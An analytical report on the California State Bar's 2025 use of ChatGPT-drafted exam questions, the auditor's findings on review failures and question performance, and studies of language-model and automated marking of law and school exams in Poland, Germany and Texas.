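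The contract required about the same number of questions in each of seven subjects but did not list the topics within them. It also let Kaplan use questions from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students, which covers only contracts, criminal law and torts. In October, staff noticed that these questions left out several topics, including police searches and confessions, and only partly covered negligence. They assumed Kaplan had no time to fill the gap. On 30 October they asked ACS Ventures, the firm that advised the State Bar on exam statistics, to write the missing questions. The deadline for going back to the NCBE's questions passed two days later.

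ACS had already written 14 questions that autumn for an experimental exam in November, because it had advised the State Bar to try out 49 new questions and Kaplan's contract provided only 35. According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS wrote prompts for the topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results to give them a standard structure. It did not check whether the questions were legally accurate, free of bias or suitable for new lawyers. Kaplan's lawyers, however, reviewed its questions several times before delivering them.

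### Who knew

The State Bar's former director of admissions and her office's special counsel discussed AI-drafted questions with ACS in May 2024. Neither they nor other staff told the executive director, the Committee of Bar Examiners or the Board of Trustees that ACS was writing questions with AI. According to the California State Auditor, nobody now at the State Bar can say who made the decision. Kaplan's contract had terms on the use of AI. ACS's contract had none on AI or on writing questions, so staff relied on a clause about additional research and advice.

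The California Supreme Court, which must approve significant changes to the exam, didn't know either. The petition it approved in October 2024 described only questions from Kaplan and from the first-year exam. That month, the court also recommended that the State Bar look into AI as a way to make testing cheaper and more reliable, so the staff might well have got permission if they had asked.

The panels also reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. This guarded against bias based on the source, but it meant that no reviewer could give the ChatGPT drafts the legal check that Kaplan's questions had already received.

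### What each review missed

| Step | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panels of lawyers and law-school staff | Check topic, accuracy, difficulty and bias | The State Bar had no written criteria for choosing the 17 panellists |
| Expert review | Check the law and the answer key, and edit the question | One expert covered all seven subjects, and 23 questions skipped this step |
| Experimental exam | Show how questions perform before they count | Only 35 of the 200 questions had gone through it |
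| State Bar approval | Decide which questions to use | Staff approved questions with possible legal errors |
| Final expert review | Find remaining errors | It came too late for corrections |

The NCBE employs two independent experts for each subject, 14 in all. The State Bar gave all 200 questions to one generalist, who had to review them in eight batches under time pressure.

The 23 questions that had no expert review came from the November experiment. Staff had no time to review them before the experiment and did not want to edit them afterwards, because new wording would have made the November statistics unusable. An examining body can avoid this problem by completing the legal review first and then pretesting the final wording. Pretesting can't replace the review, because a question's statistics will look good if well-prepared candidates and the answer key share a mistake. Two of the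 23 questions were among the best performers in November but later turned out to have possible legal errors.

The State Bar of California told the Supreme Court that an expert had reviewed every question before the exam. That is true only because the expert reviewed all 200 again 12 days before the exam, after the State Bar had printed the papers and uploaded the questions. He found 60 questions that needed small corrections to wording or grammar, and six more that might be legally wrong. Candidates received all 66 unchanged, and the State Bar later excluded the six from scoring.

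The State Bar removed 29 questions from scoring in total. The panels had found problems in 17 of these (59%). The expert had seen 25 of them and, in his first review, approved them all after his own edits. The California State Auditor argues that the reviews should have identified nearly all the questions with problems. That is a little harsh, because reviewers can't easily predict candidates' answers by reading a question, and the State Bar removed some of the 29 for reasons other than poor performance.

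The audit shows that, in his final review, the expert asked for small corrections to 7 of the 23 removed questions (30%), not counting the six with possible legal errors, and to 53 of the 171 scored ones (31%). His corrections therefore didn't indicate which questions would perform badly. They may still have been worth making, but an examining body can't rely on that kind of editing to find faulty questions.

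### How the AI-written questions performed

After the exam, ACS calculated how many candidates answered each question correctly and how well each question separated strong candidates from weak ones. The second measure, called discrimination, compares success on one question with the score on the whole exam. If a question has negative discrimination, weaker candidates answered it correctly more often than stronger ones, which suggests that the question is misleading or the answer key is wrong. ACS also flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, and those where nearly everyone chose the same one or two options.

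The first three rows of results below come from the California State Auditor. The last two are counts from the question lists in the State Bar's petition.

| | AI-written | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Removed for negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
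| Removed with a possible legal error | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The three sources differed more than their overall removal rates suggest. The State Bar removed each AI-written question on the list because it had negative discrimination. It also removed 12 Kaplan and first-year questions, either because they might be legally wrong or because it wanted to score about 25 questions per subject. One of those 12, a first-year contracts question, had met all the statistical targets.

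In three of the six AI-written questions that the State Bar removed, more candidates chose one of the other options than chose the answer in the key. In one question on criminal law and procedure, 58% chose option A and 28% chose B, the answer in the key. The key may have been wrong, or the question may have been ambiguous or just difficult.

None of the six questions that the expert thought might be legally wrong came from ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that its questions were accurate. If ChatGPT's 29 questions were as likely as the other 171 to contain a possible legal error, there would still be a 39% chance that none of the six came from ChatGPT.

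### What the comparison can support

Because only 29 questions were AI-written, the 95% interval for their rate of performance problems is wide, at about 28% to 62%, compared with 11% to 22% for the other 171. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If all 200 questions had been equally prone to problems, fewer than one in a thousand random groups of 29 would include 13 or more problem questions. The difference in removal rates is much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce six or more removals among the 29 more than one time in five.

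These calculations treat the 29 questions as independent, but 14 were on criminal law and procedure and seven were on torts. Questions that one firm generates with similar prompts about a few topics probably share faults, so they provide less evidence than 29 independent questions would.

Subject alone doesn't explain the gap. In criminal law and procedure, 8 of the 14 AI-written questions had performance problems, compared with 1 of the 15 from other sources. In torts, 4 of the 7 AI-written questions had problems, compared with 7 of the 21 from other sources. But ACS was filling gaps in particular topics, and those topics may be harder to write good questions about. Kaplan wrote only four questions in criminal law and procedure, so there is little to compare ACS's work with.

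Eleven of the 29 AI-written questions were on the exam because they had done well in the November pretest, which should have made ChatGPT's results look better. Only 24 of Kaplan's 117 questions were chosen this way, yet Kaplan's did better overall. ACS had written two questions per subject for the November experiment, so the eight AI-written questions outside criminal law and torts were probably all pretested. One of those eight had performance problems, compared with 12 of the 21 in criminal law and torts. Pretesting may have removed most of the bad drafts, but the difference in topics could also explain the gap.

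The two sets of questions also differed in how much they were revised. Kaplan's lawyers checked their own work and revised it again after the panels commented, while ACS gave ChatGPT's drafts only a structural edit. The results are good evidence that lightly edited ChatGPT drafts from late 2024 performed worse than questions that lawyers had written and revised, but little evidence of what lawyers could produce with a 2026 model if they checked each draft properly.

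The 23 AI-written questions that remained after the removals had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for Kaplan's questions and 0.19 for the first-year questions. Removing all 29 questions raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89, where the State Bar wants at least 0.80. Statistical analysis after an exam can thus limit the damage from poor questions, but candidates will already have spent time on them.

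### Why the pass rate rose to 65%

About 65% of candidates passed, nearly twice the usual share for a February exam in California. The rate was high because the State Bar and the Supreme Court changed the scoring to compensate for repeated failures of the exam platform, not because of the AI-written questions. More than half of the candidates who answered a survey question about technical problems reported crashes.

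| Scoring change | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Estimate without any changes | 36% |
| Lower pass mark, and estimated scores for missing answers | up 22 points |
| The higher of two readings of a written answer, instead of the average | up 5.4 points |
| Essay scores in place of lower scores on the practical legal task | up 1.9 points |
| Final result | 65.3% |

ChatGPT's questions could have only a small effect on the result. They made up 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions, and the multiple-choice section counts for half of the exam, so they carried less than 7% of the total marks. They were slightly easier than the others. Candidates answered an average of 70% of them correctly, compared with about 65% of the others, which amounts to about one extra correct answer per candidate over 23 questions.

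The lower pass mark had a much larger effect. A panel of lawyers and law teachers judged that a minimally competent lawyer should answer 129 of the 171 questions correctly. ACS's statistician recommended 120, partly because of earlier results, and the Committee of Bar Examiners chose 114 because of the technical failures. By the statistician's estimate of how much scores vary by chance, a candidate who would normally get 120 has only about a 2.5% chance of scoring below 114. But a candidate who would normally get 114 now has an even chance of reaching the pass mark. The committee accepted more wrong passes to avoid failing competent people whose computers had crashed. It would have had to weigh these two errors with any set of questions.

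In California, some written answers get a second reading, and the State Bar normally averages the two scores. Using the higher score instead let 227 more people pass. Disagreements between human readers can therefore affect who passes, and any comparison with machine marking has to take them into account.

### What the auditor recommended

The California State Auditor concludes that using AI to develop questions "was not inherently problematic". It criticises the State Bar for introducing AI without an open, structured process and without telling its own leaders. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports a ban, because the review also let through faulty questions written by people, including all six questions with possible legal errors.

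The auditor recommends that the State Bar decide which topics an exam should cover before anyone writes questions. Every question, whatever its source, should then go through the same review, early enough for staff to make corrections. Any request for work outside a contractor's agreed duties should need a manager's approval, and staff should refer substantial changes in how they develop exams to the organisation's leaders. The State Bar has agreed to all the recommendations.

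The auditor also wants different contractors to handle different stages. ACS wrote questions, ran the panels that reviewed them and then analysed how well the questions performed. The auditor says this creates the appearance of a conflict of interest, but does not accuse ACS of favouring its own questions. ACS excluded every question with negative discrimination, including six of its own. An outside analyst would still be better placed to make less clear-cut decisions, such as whether to keep a weak question because the exam needs one on that topic.

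Since November 2025, staff have needed the Board's approval to use AI in drafting bar exam questions. The Committee of Bar Examiners has also approved a plan to replace the single reviewer with 21 experts, three in each subject. Planting faulty questions among those under review would show how many errors the experts catch.

None of the recommendations expressly requires the State Bar to pretest every question. The NCBE does so, typically by including 25 unscored questions in each exam. At that rate, a body that gives every candidate the same questions would need seven exams, or three and a half years, to pretest 175 new ones. A new exam can't reach that standard quickly, which is a reason to keep using established questions until the new ones are ready. The State Bar may do something similar. As of July 2026, it had asked the Supreme Court to adopt the NCBE's new bar exam from July 2028,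 which could end its need to write multiple-choice questions.

### A model as examiner in Poland

Marking essays is a harder task for software than marking multiple-choice answers, because a good essay can take many forms.

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 exam to three language models after the human candidates had finished. The models had the same time limits, and the researchers did not correct their output. The official exam committee then marked the answers.

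In the written part, candidates have 120 minutes to write a judgment on a set of facts. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark judgments written by models, using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Use of existing, relevant legal provisions | 30 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 |
| Structure of the judgment | 20 |
| Wording of the ruling itself | 10 |
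| Legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style | 10 |

The committee failed every model on this part, and GPT-4o's marks often differed from the committee's even though its instructions contained the official criteria. It apparently had to judge each paper without a sample solution. To give the right mark for legal provisions, for instance, an examiner has to know Polish procurement law well enough to notice that a cited article doesn't exist or doesn't apply. Structure, wording and style account for up to 40 points, so a fluent paper could earn many of them while getting the law wrong.

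The study's warning applies to one model used in one way, so its title is broader than its evidence. GPT-4o is out of date, and it marked exam papers written by language models. Human candidates make different mistakes, and their prose is probably a better guide to what they know, so the size of the disagreement might differ for their papers.

The multiple-choice results give another reason to test a marking system on exams that were not used to tune it. The researchers tuned their most elaborate retrieval system on 250 questions from earlier years. With that system, GPT-4.1 answered 88.4% of those questions correctly, but 74% of the 50 questions on the 2025 exam. With a simpler system, it got 84% on the 2025 exam. Fifty questions are too few to rank the two systems reliably, but the score on the old questions was a poor guide to the score on the new ones.

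### Agreement with examiners in Germany

Sample solutions and detailed marking guides make exams easier for language models to mark. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, 2026) tested 27 models on marking German criminal and public law exam answers, giving them progressively more information about the task. With a sample solution and a marking guide, the best agreement with expert marks was 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law.

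These figures are values of quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

Kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two markers ÷ average squared gap between randomly paired marks)

Kappa is 1 when the marks are identical and about 0 when a marker does no better than chance. German law exams are usually marked from 0 to 18 points, with 4 needed to pass. Suppose the model's marks and the expert's both have a standard deviation of 3 points and the same average. Randomly paired marks would have an average squared gap of 9 + 9 = 18. A kappa of 0.91 means an average squared gap of 0.09 × 18 = 1.62, or a typical gap of about 1.3 points. At 0.60, the typical gap is about 2.7 points, which is a lot when the pass mark is 4.

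Even a high kappa doesn't show how often a marker wrongly passes or fails candidates. Suppose a model marks 100 scripts and is always exactly one point out, too high as often as too low. With the same spread of marks, its kappa would be about 0.95. But if the pass mark is 4, and 12 scripts deserve 3 points and 12 deserve 4, the model will wrongly pass about six candidates and wrongly fail about six. An examining body should therefore ask for both error rates at the pass mark as well as the kappa.

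The 0.91 is also the best result from many combinations of models and instructions, so it may partly reflect luck, and a new exam could produce a lower figure. The 0.60 is hard to judge without knowing how closely two human examiners agree on the same criminal law scripts. The model may be about as consistent as a second examiner if they agree no better than that, but it is clearly worse if they reach 0.85.

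Combining the marks of several models raised agreement by up to 0.15 over the best model in the group. On the Colombian benchmark, by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best one alone. The difference may be because marks are numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If one model marks two points too high and another two points too low, their average is right, but a vote between two wrong options can't produce the correct answer. Averaging also can't correct a fault that all the models share, such as giving too much credit for confident prose.

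Al Zubaer presents the method as a way to give students quicker feedback and let them test themselves, because there are too few qualified markers. Practice essays are a sensible place to start because a student who gets a strange mark can ignore it or ask a tutor, while a candidate in a licensing exam would have to appeal.

### Texas school tests

Texas uses machine marking for decisions about far more people, although in school tests rather than licensing exams. Since the 2023–24 school year, the Texas Education Agency has used a scoring program for written answers in the state's standardised tests (STAAR). When the agency introduced the program, it said it was different from generative AI such as ChatGPT. The program was trained on about 3,000 human-scored answers to each question, and it gives each new answer a score and a confidence level. Answers with low confidence levels, or that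 look unlike the training answers, go to a human scorer. The agency expected people to score about a quarter of the answers in spring 2024.

Referring only low-confidence answers to human scorers saves their time for the answers that seem to need it, but it depends on how well the program's confidence matches its accuracy. If the program gives an unusual but excellent essay the wrong score with high confidence, no human scorer will see the essay, and checking only the referred answers will never reveal the error.

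Some errors come to light when families or schools ask for a new score. The share of these scores that change can't be treated as the program's error rate, because the people who ask are not a random sample. They usually ask because a score looks too low, and hardly ever because it looks too high. The state has also charged a fee that it waives if the score goes up, which discourages requests with little chance of success.

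Suppose the program scores 100,000 answers and gets 6,000 wrong, half of them too low and half too high. Schools ask for new scores on 2,000 answers, and human scorers raise 800 of them. The success rate for requests is 40%, well above the true error rate of 6%. Dividing the 800 changes by all 100,000 answers gives 0.8%, which is too low because it counts every answer that nobody questioned as correct. The rescoring also misses all 3,000 scores that were too high, which in a licensing exam would include those of candidates who should have failed but passed.

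Part of the 40% could be ordinary disagreement about scores rather than mistakes by the program. A second person would also change some scores that a first person had given.

To estimate the real error rate, an agency has to have two people score a random sample of all the answers, without seeing the program's scores or each other's. The difference between their scores shows how much disagreement is normal. The sample should include enough of the answers the program scored with high confidence, since nobody else checks those. For a licensing exam, it should also include extra scripts from just above and just below the pass mark, where a one-point error can decide whether someone gets a licence.
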